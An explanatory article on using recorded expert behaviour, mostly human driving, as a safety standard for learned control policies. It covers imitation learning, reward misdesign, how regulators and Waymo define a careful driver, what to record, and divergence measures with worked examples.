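# Expert demonstrations as the target for safe control policies

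## Why expert behaviour is used as a safety target

Imitation learning, or learning from demonstration, is a family of methods for building a machine's control program from recordings of an expert at the task. The expert may be a human, such as a driver or pilot, or an older controller that engineers trust. Most work in the field uses the recordings to teach the machine how to do the task. Engineers can also use them as a safety standard. They accept a new controller as long as its behaviour stays close to what the experts did, and treat a large departure as a reason to correct, limit or stop it.

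Drivers who notice a pedestrian at the kerb, half turned towards the road, routinely ease off the accelerator, mostly without thinking about it. A written rule for the same behaviour has to specify how near the pedestrian must be, how much to slow down, whether a child calls for more caution than an adult, and what to do if the car behind is following too closely.

### Why the requirement is hard to write

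In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. Its designers write a reward function, a formula that scores each step, and the program searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that a reward function for highway driving would have to weigh following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, speed, choice of lane, and how often to change lanes. The designers must give each item a number that sets its importance relative to the others. Abbeel and Ng said they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward for "driving well."

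Published reward functions for driving can rank unsafe behaviour above safe behaviour. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) used nine reward functions from the research literature to score two simple trips, one in which the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before each function scored staying parked above driving. Even the strictest function still favoured driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old.

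Designers can raise the penalty for crashing, but a program that still drives badly may then learn, correctly, that its best option is not to move. Knox and colleagues think that starting with a good enough policy can avoid this problem, and recorded human driving is one source of such a policy. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the main vehicle safety standards don't define safety in a way that a designer could turn into a reward. The review also notes that formulas which only penalise collisions give a near miss the same score as passing at a safe distance.

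Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, described real-time control skills as ordinarily tacit, meaning that experts cannot put them into words. A learning program could nonetheless construct working rules from a large enough sample of what an expert saw and did. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that learning from demonstrations can also be safer than letting a robot explore freely. This matters where mistakes have serious consequences, because a robot that learns by trial and error will make some mistakes as it learns.

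### Origins

Early work on the method was mostly about vehicles. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van. In *ALVINN*, he trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images instead of a driver's behaviour, and it then followed a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. By November 1990 he had a version that learned in under five minutes by watching a person drive, which he reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990).

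Aircraft came next. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) built an autopilot from the log of a flight simulator. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes how three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times, producing about 90,000 recorded events. A program then condensed each pilot's events into if-then rules.

Around 2000, some researchers began trying to infer what the expert was aiming at. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, set out the mathematics for extracting a reward function from observed behaviour. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng built apprenticeship learning on it, aiming for a controller that performs about as well as the expert even if nobody ever recovers the expert's true reward. Safety was hardly a goal of these early systems, which first had to show that a machine could learn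 a skill from a recording.

### From a log to a distribution

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's speed and its distance from the nearest pedestrian. An *action* is what the controller does next. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that an expert produced.

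A car on the road runs in a *closed loop*: its own actions help to decide which states it meets next. A driver who brakes early reaches the pedestrian at 20 kilometres an hour, and one who brakes late reaches the same pedestrian at 50. A comparison of two drivers therefore has to cover the situations they get themselves into as well as what they do there. The *occupancy measure* captures both. For a policy π it is

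ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The factor (1 − γ) makes the values add up to one. The result is the discounted share of steps that the policy spends in state s taking action a. It is also a share of time if all steps last equally long; otherwise, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes, each visit needs weighting by its duration.

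Suppose a log covers 100 seconds of an expert's driving, with one entry per second, and records only two states and two actions.

| State | Keeps speed | Slows down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road clear | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Pedestrian near | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Dividing every cell by 100 estimates the occupancy measure without discounting: 0.76, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.19. (With γ at 0.99, the last second would count about 37% as much as the first.) Dividing each cell by its row total estimates the expert's policy. For example, when a pedestrian is near, this driver slows down with probability 19/20, or 0.95. Either set of numbers can serve as the target distribution, which a new controller should match or stay near.

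The accuracy of the estimate depends on the log. The single entry in which the driver kept speed near a pedestrian may be a lapse, or the pedestrian may have been walking away from the road, a detail that two states cannot represent. A log can also miss failures by chance. If a driver fails to slow one time in twenty, and the encounters are independent, about 36% of logs with 20 encounters will contain no failures, and the probability of failure estimated from those logs will be zero.

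Converting trajectories to an occupancy measure also loses information about how actions combine over a whole trip. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) explains that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy of the kind defined above, so matching the measure fixes the action probabilities. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) points out that this still leaves the pattern of whole trips open. For example, two drivers might each meet two pedestrians per trip. The first tosses a coin once per trip and slows for both pedestrians or for neither, while the second tosses a coin at every pedestrian. Both slow at half of their encounters, and their occupancy measures are the same. But the first driver fails to slow for at least one pedestrian on half of all trips, and the second on three-quarters. Matching the occupancy measure is therefore not enough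 for a requirement that covers a whole trip, such as "never pass a pedestrian at full speed".

### Four uses of the distribution

The simplest way to use expert behaviour is to copy it. In *behavioural cloning*, a program learns to predict the expert's action from the recorded state, and the policy is to take the predicted action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the training signal as the difference between the machine's action and the expert's.

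Expert demonstrations can also be evidence of limits that nobody wrote down. A driver who slows near a pedestrian gives up time. If the analyst knows that the driver wanted to arrive early, the lost time points to a *constraint*, a condition that a safe policy must not break. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines the task as recovering the constraint that an expert satisfies while maximising a known reward. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) describes the evidence as highly rewarding behaviour that the expert chose not to take. Its example is off-road driving, where the driver must avoid terrain that would flip the vehicle. This limit is easy to state but hard to write as a formula. Such a limit may also apply on roads the expert never drove.

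Designers who want a controller to do better than the expert can still use the expert's demonstrations to limit how far it strays. An optimiser searches for faster or smoother behaviour but is penalised for moving away from a *base policy*, which is often an imitation of the expert. Abbeel and Ng describe an early relative of this idea from 1997, a robot arm whose reward fell with the square of its distance from a demonstrated path. They add that this would fail on a highway, where the traffic is different every time, so for driving the penalty has to apply to the choice of action in each state instead of the path. A looser approach starts with a policy learned from experts but has no penalty to keep later learning close to it. AlphaGo, the program that beat a human master at Go, began with a policy learned from human play, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* by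 Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018).

Finally, the distribution can be used to measure the controller without changing it. *Injective State-Image Mapping facilitates Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a classifier that estimates how likely a given state and action are to have come from the expert rather than the machine. That classifier is used to train a policy, but a similar score could drive a *run-time monitor*, a program that raises an alarm when behaviour looks abnormal. Gammelli and colleagues describe a related method in which the machine estimates its confidence in each state and calls in the expert when the value falls below a threshold.

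An error in the record causes a different problem in each use. A cloned policy will repeat the driver's one-second failure to slow about one time in twenty. An analyst looking for hidden limits may conclude that the limit the driver broke does not exist. An optimiser anchored to the expert's behaviour is penalised slightly for removing the lapse, and a monitor may accept the lapse as ordinary driving.

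### Normal, safe and competent

Behaviour is *normal* if it is frequent in the record, *safe* if it does not cause harm, and *competent* if it achieves the task. A distribution estimated from a log measures only whether behaviour is normal. The approach rests on the hope that good experts' normal behaviour is also safe and competent. It often is, but for any two of these properties, behaviour can have one without the other.

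A demonstrator's normal behaviour can be unsafe, and Abbeel and Ng tested this case deliberately. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. One style, called "nasty", was to hit as many cars as possible, and another was to stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars. The algorithm imitated all five, as it was designed to reproduce the demonstrated style whether or not it was safe. The nasty demonstrator was in collision for about 11.7% of the discounted time, and the learned policy for 13.3%.

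An action can also be safe but unusual by the standard of the demonstrations, as with ALVINN, a neural network trained to steer a van. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recorded driving never shows how to steer back from the edge, which is what a straying van needs to do. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau addressed this by shifting each camera image sideways to make 14 extra views, each with a steering direction adjusted to bring the van back.

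Behaviour can be safe without being competent, as with the parked car of Knox and colleagues, which never arrives. The reverse is also possible, as with a courier who delivers every parcel on time by passing pedestrians at full speed. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, therefore assess a robot's safety, which they define as keeping risks within stated limits, separately from how well it maintains its task performance.

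Bain and Sammut's work with pilots shows that normal behaviour and competent behaviour can differ. A pilot can hold a steady altitude by adjusting the throttle or by repeatedly correcting with the elevators. Both methods work, but each looks abnormal against the log of a pilot who uses the other, which is partly why the researchers built a separate autopilot for each person. The logs also contained many spurious actions, and corrections that a pilot needed only because of a moment's inattention. These were normal but contributed nothing to the flight. The learning program removed many of them and flew very smoothly, an improvement that would have counted as a fault under a strict measure of distance from the pilots' behaviour.

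### Two assumptions

Using the record of an expert's behaviour as a safety target assumes that the expert is safe enough and that the record covers the situations the policy will meet. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) describes similar assumptions in the field, namely that the expert behaves optimally and that there are enough demonstrations to cover the environment. Gammelli and colleagues require only behaviour that is "optimal, or at least good". Safety is a different requirement, which even a slow and overcautious driver can meet if the designers can accept the rate at which that driver causes harm.

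That rate matters because a policy that behaves much like the expert will have a similar one. Abbeel and Ng prove a result of this kind. They describe driving by a list of features, such as being in collision or being in the right lane, and add up the discounted amount of each over a run. If the learned policy's totals are within ε of the expert's (measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists), then the two policies' scores also differ by at most ε under any reward that is a weighted sum of the features, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most one. So a policy that matches a driver on collisions will be about as careful or careless as that driver. The guarantee covers only the listed features. In their simulator these were the car's lane position and the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, so the guarantee would not have covered collisions with pedestrians.

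The amount of data is another difficulty. Abbeel and Ng give a formula for how many demonstrations are enough for their guarantee. With 15 features, as in their simulator, 95% confidence and an allowed error of a tenth of the discounted time, it gives roughly 19,000 runs. This is a worst-case bound, and in practice one two-minute drive per style was enough. But an error of a tenth is far too large for collisions, which should take up almost none of the time, so a policy could match the expert on average to within that error and still collide far more often.

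Gaps in coverage cause more abrupt failures. Bain and Sammut found that a clone "can fail entirely" in a situation outside the range of its training data. The invented log above has no row for a pedestrian on an icy road, so what a policy learned from it does there will depend on the learning method, not on evidence from the expert. Such gaps are more likely to matter in closed-loop operation, because the policy's own small errors can carry it into states that the expert never visited.

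The two assumptions also conflict. A very careful driver seldom gets close enough to a pedestrian to need an emergency stop, so the safest experts tend to provide the fewest examples of emergencies. Pomerleau recognised this problem before ALVINN learned from a human driver, and wrote that the network must also be shown how to recover from mistakes. Someone then has to make or simulate those mistakes, and whoever records them has to ensure that the machine learns the recovery but not the error before it.

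## Choosing the experts and recording what they do

The safety standard set by recorded driving depends on who was driving. Designers can use the whole population of drivers as the expert, or a selected group of skilled drivers, a model of a good driver, or an algorithm that engineers already trust. A policy that closely copies the expert causes harm at roughly the same rate, so choosing the expert also means deciding how much risk to accept.

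### Whose behaviour counts

Recordings of ordinary drivers are plentiful, and they show a level of risk that the public already lives with. They also include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, counts such people among "average drivers", along with people who are skilled enough to be competent but are not always careful. A policy that copies the whole population also copies these lapses, as often as they occur. Population data are therefore more useful for comparing crash rates than for deciding what a car should do next.

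Selecting a skilled group removes many of the worst drivers. According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a standard for lane-keeping systems that defines a careful and competent driver as someone proficient enough to enter a training programme for driving examiners. But a driving test shows how people drive when an examiner is watching, and those who pass may still get tired or roll through stop signs. The British draft principles select by condition instead of qualification. Where developers use human data, it should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and following traffic rules. The same person's driving could therefore qualify at some times and not at others. Somebody has to label the recordings for each condition, and their judgements become part of the standard.

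A model of a good driver lapses only if its designers make it, and engineers can put it into crashes that nobody would stage with real people. But it is hard to make the model behave like a person. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) rebuilt a driver model from the research literature and trained it on each of 3,279 lane changes by human drivers on a fairly busy highway. Under the same conditions, the trained model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases and kept unrealistic safety margins in the rest.

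An algorithm can serve as the expert if engineers already trust it. For example, PDM-lite, a rule-based driver, produced the training data for a driving model called SimLingo (Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues, 2026, *PersonaDrive*). Such a program can repeat the same emergency a thousand times, and engineers can read its rules when it does something odd. But somebody had to write those rules, which is the work that demonstrations were supposed to avoid. Its mistakes are also systematic. A person who misjudges a junction once will usually get it right in other runs, but a faulty rule produces the same error every time, so the record contains no correct examples to contradict it.

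### The UN standard

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules require such systems to match or exceed a competent human driver. The draft text, as quoted by the Department for Transport, sets out "as a general concept" that a system should be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver". The word "careful" matters because a skilled driver who reads messages at the wheel is competent but not careful.

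Draft Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the underlying treaty six months to object. The regulation will be considered adopted and take effect unless more than one-fifth of them object.

Nobody has settled how to measure a competent and careful driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, supported the parallel global technical regulation but objected that this requirement "lacks objective measurement criteria". The draft did not define the human baseline or explain how a manufacturer would show that its system was equivalent. Britain's Department for Transport asked the public and industry for evidence, but no clear definition emerged. Most respondents listed behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and driving smoothly, and the department has based its draft principles on behaviours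 too. It decided against a numerical target, partly because early deployments will be too small to show with statistical confidence whether a fleet has met one.

A proposed guidance note would largely let manufacturers decide what counts as a competent and careful driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they should explain how they determine and apply the concept, and may use a reference driver, a set of behaviours or both, with no approach presumed better. Two companies could therefore both claim to match a competent and careful driver while meaning quite different drivers. The note also calls for careful selection and processing of data on driver populations. The subject is on the agenda for a UN working group's meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

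### A driver reduced to parameters

An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157 from 2021, was more concrete. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane, and it also refers to a careful and competent human driver. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that the regulation represents this driver with two mathematical models, one of them a Japanese model based on reaction time. The models set benchmarks for three types of traffic scenario.

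The reaction time assumed for a model driver can determine whether a collision counts as preventable. In an invented example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h when an obstacle appears 25 metres ahead, and the model driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared. With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the car covers 11.1 metres before braking and another 13.8 metres while braking, so it stops just short of the obstacle. With a reaction time of 1.3 seconds, it covers 18.1 metres before braking and hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h. A regulator who chose the slower model would conclude that a careful driver could not prevent this collision, and would not expect an automated car to prevent it either.

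How the scenario is described also matters. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) notes that the method in Regulation 157 assumes particular ways of reducing traffic situations to parameters "without further consideration". The study therefore runs the driver models on both scenarios from real traffic and the simplified versions to see whether the results agree.

### NIEON and the Reference Driver

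Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, built an idealised driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict") from data on real drivers. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* defines this driver as someone who is neither sleepy nor intoxicated and looks through the windscreen at the path ahead throughout the conflict.

To build the model, Waymo had to estimate how soon such a driver reacts. Laboratory studies time people from a clear signal, such as a brake light coming on. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that traffic conflicts often have no such signal, so it is unclear when to start timing. For example, a car in the next lane may drift for several seconds before it is plainly cutting in. Waymo starts timing when events begin to contradict what the driver expected, and models the response as a gradual build-up of surprising evidence. The evidence builds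 faster when the car ahead brakes hard than when a conflict develops slowly, so the driver responds sooner.

In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), researchers fitted a distribution of response times to human drivers who had their eyes on the road when the conflict arose. A second model generates the braking or swerving. Waymo can make the standard stricter by choosing a shorter response time. It uses a smaller intercept, the fixed part of the response-time formula, for conflicts with vulnerable road users such as pedestrians than for conflicts with other vehicles. The model driver therefore responds sooner to a pedestrian, which sets a stricter standard for the car.

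Waymo says that this consistently attentive driver "simply does not exist in the human population". The response times come from real people, but real drivers sometimes glance at passengers and phones, and the fitted data exclude those moments. NIEON is in effect a compilation of many people's attentive moments. It is still not a perfect driver, since it needs a human's time to react. It provides a policy only for states after a conflict has begun, and no occupancy measure, so a comparison with NIEON cannot show whether a careful driver would have got into the conflict at all.

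Waymo's Reference Driver (ReD), announced in 2026 with researchers at TU Delft, is meant to fill this gap. It uses active inference, a neuroscience theory that people act to keep surprise low. ReD predicts what other road users will do and revises those predictions as the scene changes. As surprise accumulates, it selects braking, swerving or both, and the manoeuvre affects how the scene unfolds. NIEON mainly models when a person responds, whereas ReD also models the choice of manoeuvre and, according to Waymo, the precautions that keep a competent driver out of conflicts.

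The underlying research model, described in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), also includes two well-studied features of human perception and decision-making. One is looming, the way an approaching object grows in the driver's view. The other is evidence accumulation, in which a person acts once enough evidence has built up. The researchers tested the model in three very different scenarios, examining the manoeuvre, its timing and the likelihood of a collision.

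A theory lets ReD respond to situations that are missing from the data, but there is no human record of those situations to check its responses against. Waymo also develops the car that it measures against ReD. It has released the research code under a non-commercial licence that allows academic benchmarking, so outside researchers can at least look for errors.

### What to record

Once designers have chosen real people as the experts, they need more than a list of steering angles.

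| Record | Example in driving | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | What the driver could see and hear, and where they looked | Different situations look identical |
| Actions | Steering, throttle and brake | A change in speed does not show whether the driver braked or coasted |
| Timing | The scene in the seconds before each action | Nobody can work out how quickly the driver responded |
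| Context | Route instructions, weather, any instruction about style | Deliberate differences look like inconsistency |
| Interventions | Who or what was in control at each moment | The driver gets credit for a safety system's corrections |
| Near misses | The smallest distance to another road user | A lucky run looks the same as a safe one |

Srewa and colleagues collected most of the first four. They asked 15 people to drive routes in a simulator, and recorded the front camera image, speed, throttle, steering, route command and target positions. For each frame they also stored the car's next ten positions, a quarter of a second apart. Afterwards they added descriptions of the scene and explanations of the driver's actions. These annotations help, but they may leave out what the driver noticed.

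When a safety driver takes over from a self-driving car, the log records what the driver did next but not what the car would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulations of what might have happened without the takeover. The simulations needed models of how nearby drivers would have reacted, which Waymo calibrated on real collisions and near-collisions.

### Context that the log leaves out

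Suppose that 70% of the pedestrians standing near a road are about to cross. An expert can tell which ones from their posture and gaze, always slows for them, and never slows for the others. The log says only "pedestrian near". If *u* stands for what the expert noticed, the policy estimated from the log is

π̂(slow | near) = Σᵤ P(u | near) π(slow | near, u) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

A policy that matches this figure slows at random in 70% of encounters, whatever the pedestrian is doing. It fails to slow for 30% of the people who are about to cross, whereas the expert always slows for them. Yet the policy's distance from the recorded distribution is zero, and a run-time monitor built from the same log would not flag it. More data would not help, because a million encounters recorded this way would still give 0.7.

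The remedy is to record more of what the expert knew. Srewa and colleagues describe two similar-looking intersections where the driver turns at one and goes straight on at the other. The route command explains the difference, which can't be worked out from the camera image. When they trained their system to find comparable past situations, they deliberately included pairs of frames that looked alike but had different commands or speeds, and penalised it more heavily for confusing them.

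An algorithm used as the expert can also rely on context hidden from the learner. In a simulator, a program may have the exact position of a pedestrian behind a parked lorry and slow down early. A learner that has only the camera image gets examples of braking on an apparently empty road and has no way to work out when to do the same.

### Several drivers in one record

Pooling demonstrations from several drivers gives more data and covers more situations, but it can produce behaviour that none of the drivers would choose. If half the drivers pass a stopped van on the left and half on the right, a policy that predicts their average steering will drive into the van. A policy that gives a probability to each action can avoid this by choosing one side.

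A less obvious problem is that the mix of drivers changes from state to state. If driver group *i* contributes a share wᵢ of the record and spends a share ρᵢ(s) of its time in state *s*, the pooled policy is

π(a | s) = Σᵢ wᵢ ρᵢ(s) πᵢ(a | s) / Σᵢ wᵢ ρᵢ(s).

Suppose careful drivers contribute 90% of a record and spend 0.1% of their time too close to the car in front, while careless drivers contribute the other 10% and spend 5% of their time too close. The careless drivers supply about 85% (0.005 / 0.0059) of the examples of what to do when too close. They may be well practised at it, but they are not the drivers the designers meant to copy.

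Labeling each demonstration by driver and style lets researchers separate the demonstrations later. In the study by Srewa and colleagues, each participant drove each of their routes three times, under instructions to be conservative, neutral or aggressive. The researchers kept a separate database for each style, and their driving agent retrieves examples only from the database it is told to use. The agent's average speed was 19.8% higher in the aggressive style than in the conservative one. However, the labels describe how the drivers were asked to drive, and a conservative style is not necessarily safe.

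### Missing emergencies and assisted demonstrations

That dataset has 29,777 frames, or about two hours of driving at four frames a second, across 21 types of scenario. Even very bad driving would produce few real emergencies in two hours. Designers can stage emergencies in a simulator, but people who expect a test may respond differently from people driving to work. Naturalistic records of crashes and near-crashes avoid that problem, but they over-represent drivers who get into trouble. This is one reason to separate attentive drivers from the rest, as Waymo did for NIEON.

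Another option is to let people attempt dangerous tasks with help from a safety system. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, an early study of this idea, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) asked 20 people to fly a simulated lunar lander. Each person flew ten times without help and ten times with help in each of three settings: an open space, one with moving obstacles and one with a narrow passage. The safety system had no information about where the pilot wanted to go. It took control when the lander got too close to an obstacle. At other times, it let through the pilot's commands that broadly matched its own and blocked the rest.

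Pilots completed 96.0% of flights safely with help and 38.5% without it. None of those who began without help got through the narrow passage unaided. Help also made their flying slower and steadier. In the open setting, successful flights averaged 27.0 seconds with help and 15.5 without, and the assisted ones ended at about a third of the speed with the lander much closer to upright. The record therefore describes the joint behaviour of the pilot and the safety system.

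Broad and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the successful assisted flights. The network could not avoid the obstacles in the narrow passage on its own, but all of its flights avoided them when the safety system was switched back on. Newer learning methods might do better unaided, but part of the safety in the demonstrations would still come from a system that the learned policy lacks. A useful log of assisted driving or flying therefore stores the person's command, the safety system's command and the one that reached the machine, because nobody can tell from the last alone how much of the safe behaviour came from the expert.

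## Measuring how far a policy departs from the experts

Once designers have a record of expert behaviour, they need to measure how far a new policy departs from it. The result depends on what they compare and which formula they use. A policy can be almost identical to the expert under one formula and infinitely far away under another, and neither result alone shows whether the policy is safe.

### What to compare

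The simplest method is to compare the policy's action probabilities with the expert's action in each recorded state. This needs no simulator, but it covers only the states the expert reached. A policy can agree closely with the expert in those states and still drift into others where it behaves badly.

Comparing occupancy measures deals with this problem, because finding out where a policy spends its time requires running it in a closed loop. But occupancy measures leave out how actions combine over a trip, as the example of the two coin-tossing drivers showed.

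Whole trajectories contain that information, but there are far too many possible trajectories to count how often each one occurs. Researchers often use displacement error instead, the average distance between the simulated path and the recorded one. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, point out that a driver usually has several realistic options at any moment. A car that passes a stopped van on the left gets a large error if the recorded driver passed it on the right. One simulator's developers therefore ran each scene 15 times and kept only the smallest error, so 14 terrible runs would not affect the score. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, add that once a simulated car is in a dangerous situation, returning abruptly to the recorded path may not be the most realistic action.

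The last option is to compare the policy with the experts on a few chosen features, such as speed or distance to the nearest car. Analysts can estimate these features from modest amounts of data, but they learn nothing about other behaviour. A single feature can also mislead. Montali and colleagues note that a policy can reduce its collision rate to zero by never moving.

### Six distances

In the formulas below, p(x) is the probability that the expert produces outcome x, and q(x) is the probability that the policy does. An outcome can be an action, a state-action pair, a trajectory or the value of a feature.

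The *forward KL divergence* is KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)], where p(x) is the probability that the expert does x and q(x) is the probability that the policy does. It is infinite if the policy never does something that the expert sometimes does. The *reverse KL divergence* is KL(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) ln[q(x)/p(x)], which is infinite if the policy sometimes does something that the expert never does. Both are measured in nats because they use natural logarithms.

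*Jensen-Shannon divergence* is the mean of the KL divergences of p and q from their average, m = (p + q)/2: ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m). It is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693.

*Total variation distance* is ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|. This equals the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event.

The *Wasserstein distance* between two probability distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. The analyst has to decide how far apart any two outcomes are.

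*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) uses a kernel k, which scores the similarity of two samples. The squared MMD is E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)], where x and x′ are independent samples from the expert, and y and y′ are independent samples from the policy. If the two distributions are the same, the terms cancel.

### A worked example

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle. The expert brakes with probability 0.70, steers around it with probability 0.30 and never drives on. Policy A always brakes. Policy B brakes with probability 0.69, steers around the obstacle with probability 0.30 and drives on with probability 0.01.

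The forward KL for B is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.69) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.30), or about 0.010. Driving on adds nothing to the sum because the expert never does it. The forward KL for A is infinite because the steering term is 0.30 ln(0.30/0). The reverse KL for A is ln(1/0.70), or about 0.357, and the reverse KL for B is infinite because of the term 0.01 ln(0.01/0).

| Distance from the expert | Policy A | Policy B |
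|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.010 |
| Reverse KL | 0.357 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.117 | 0.003 |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Wasserstein | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| MMD | 0.42 | 0.014 |

The Wasserstein figures use a distance of one unit between braking and steering around, and 100 units between driving on and either of the other two actions. For MMD, the similarity score is 1 for identical actions and 0 otherwise.

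If driving on causes a crash, B has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of crashing within 100 such independent decisions, while A never drives on. Yet B is much closer to the expert on four of the six measures, because it moves only 1% of the probability to a different action. A is closer under Wasserstein distance only because the analyst placed driving on so far from the other actions. If that separation were less than 30 units, B would be closer under Wasserstein distance too.

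Reverse KL ranks A closer to the expert without any such judgement, but a single lapse in a long log can reverse the ranking. Suppose the expert drives on once in 10,000 decisions and steers round very slightly less often. B's reverse KL then falls from infinity to about 0.036, a tenth of A's.

The choice of KL direction also matters when a policy is too simple to copy the expert exactly. *Imitation-guided Multimodal Policy Generation from Behaviourally Diverse Demonstrations* (Zhu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2023) shows this by fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Minimising forward KL spreads the curve over both peaks, which puts a lot of probability in the gap between them. Minimising reverse KL fits one peak and ignores the other. If the peaks are two ways round an obstacle, forward KL puts a lot of probability on steering into it. Reverse KL is the better choice in this case,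 though the policy loses one of the expert's two options.

### Estimating a distance from samples

In practice, analysts have samples instead of exact probabilities. When there are only a few possible actions, they can count how often each one occurs, but a short test can miss a rare action by chance. If a test of policy B includes no case of driving on, the estimated reverse KL will be small instead of infinite. Adding a small number to every zero count keeps the estimates finite, but their values then depend on the number added.

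Steering angles and speeds vary continuously, so counting works only after an analyst sorts them into bins. Forward KL is easier to handle here than reverse KL. It equals the average of ln p(x) over the expert's actions minus the average of ln q(x) over the same actions, and the first average is the same for every policy. The analyst can therefore rank policies by the average log-probability they give to the recorded actions, without knowing the expert's probabilities.

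Reverse KL requires the expert's probability for each action the policy takes, and the log does not contain these probabilities. The analyst can fit a model of the expert, or train a classifier to tell expert samples from policy samples. Given equal numbers of each, a perfect classifier would assign x a probability D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) of coming from the expert. The reverse KL is then the average of ln[(1 − D)/D] over the policy's samples. The same classifier gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is ln 2 plus half the expert's average of ln D plus half the policy's average of ln(1 − D). With enough data to average over, an imperfect classifier underestimates the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which makes the policy look closer to the expert than it is.

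Total variation (TV) also limits how well a classifier can tell the policy's samples from the expert's. When the two kinds of sample are equally common, the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. This is 65% for policy A but only 50.5% for policy B, barely better than chance. An alarm that triggers when a classifier's score crosses a threshold has the same difficulty telling policy B from the expert.

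To estimate the Wasserstein distance for a single feature such as speed, an analyst sorts two samples of equal size, pairs them in order and averages the gaps. With several features, a computer has to search for the best pairing, and the amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of features. MMD requires only averages of the kernel k over pairs of samples, but its value depends on which kernel is chosen. If the kernel is too broad, braking 5 metres from a pedestrian will count as nearly the same as braking at 15 metres.

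Montali and colleagues list several earlier uses of these measures on simulated traffic. One group compared the curvature of paths using a Jensen-Shannon distance, and another compared speed and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) using Wasserstein distances. Wasserstein comparisons made over a whole dataset showed limited sensitivity in their own experiments. One possible reason is that errors can cancel out. A model that drives too fast in town and too slowly on motorways may still have the right overall distribution of speeds.

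### From distance to harm

Total variation gives a direct limit on how much more harm a policy can do than the expert. Let c(s, a) be a cost between 0 and 1 for taking action a in state s, such as 1 for a step that breaks a speed limit and 0 for any other step. If ρ_E and ρ_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and the policy, their average costs are Σ ρ_E c and Σ ρ_π c. The gap between them is

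Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c ≤ Σ₊ (ρ_π − ρ_E) = TV(ρ_π, ρ_E),

where Σ₊ covers only the state-action pairs in which the policy spends more time than the expert. Leaving out the other pairs removes only terms that are zero or negative, and replacing c with 1 can only make the remaining terms larger. What is left is the policy's total excess probability. Both measures sum to one, so this excess equals the policy's total shortfall elsewhere, and each is half the sum of absolute differences.

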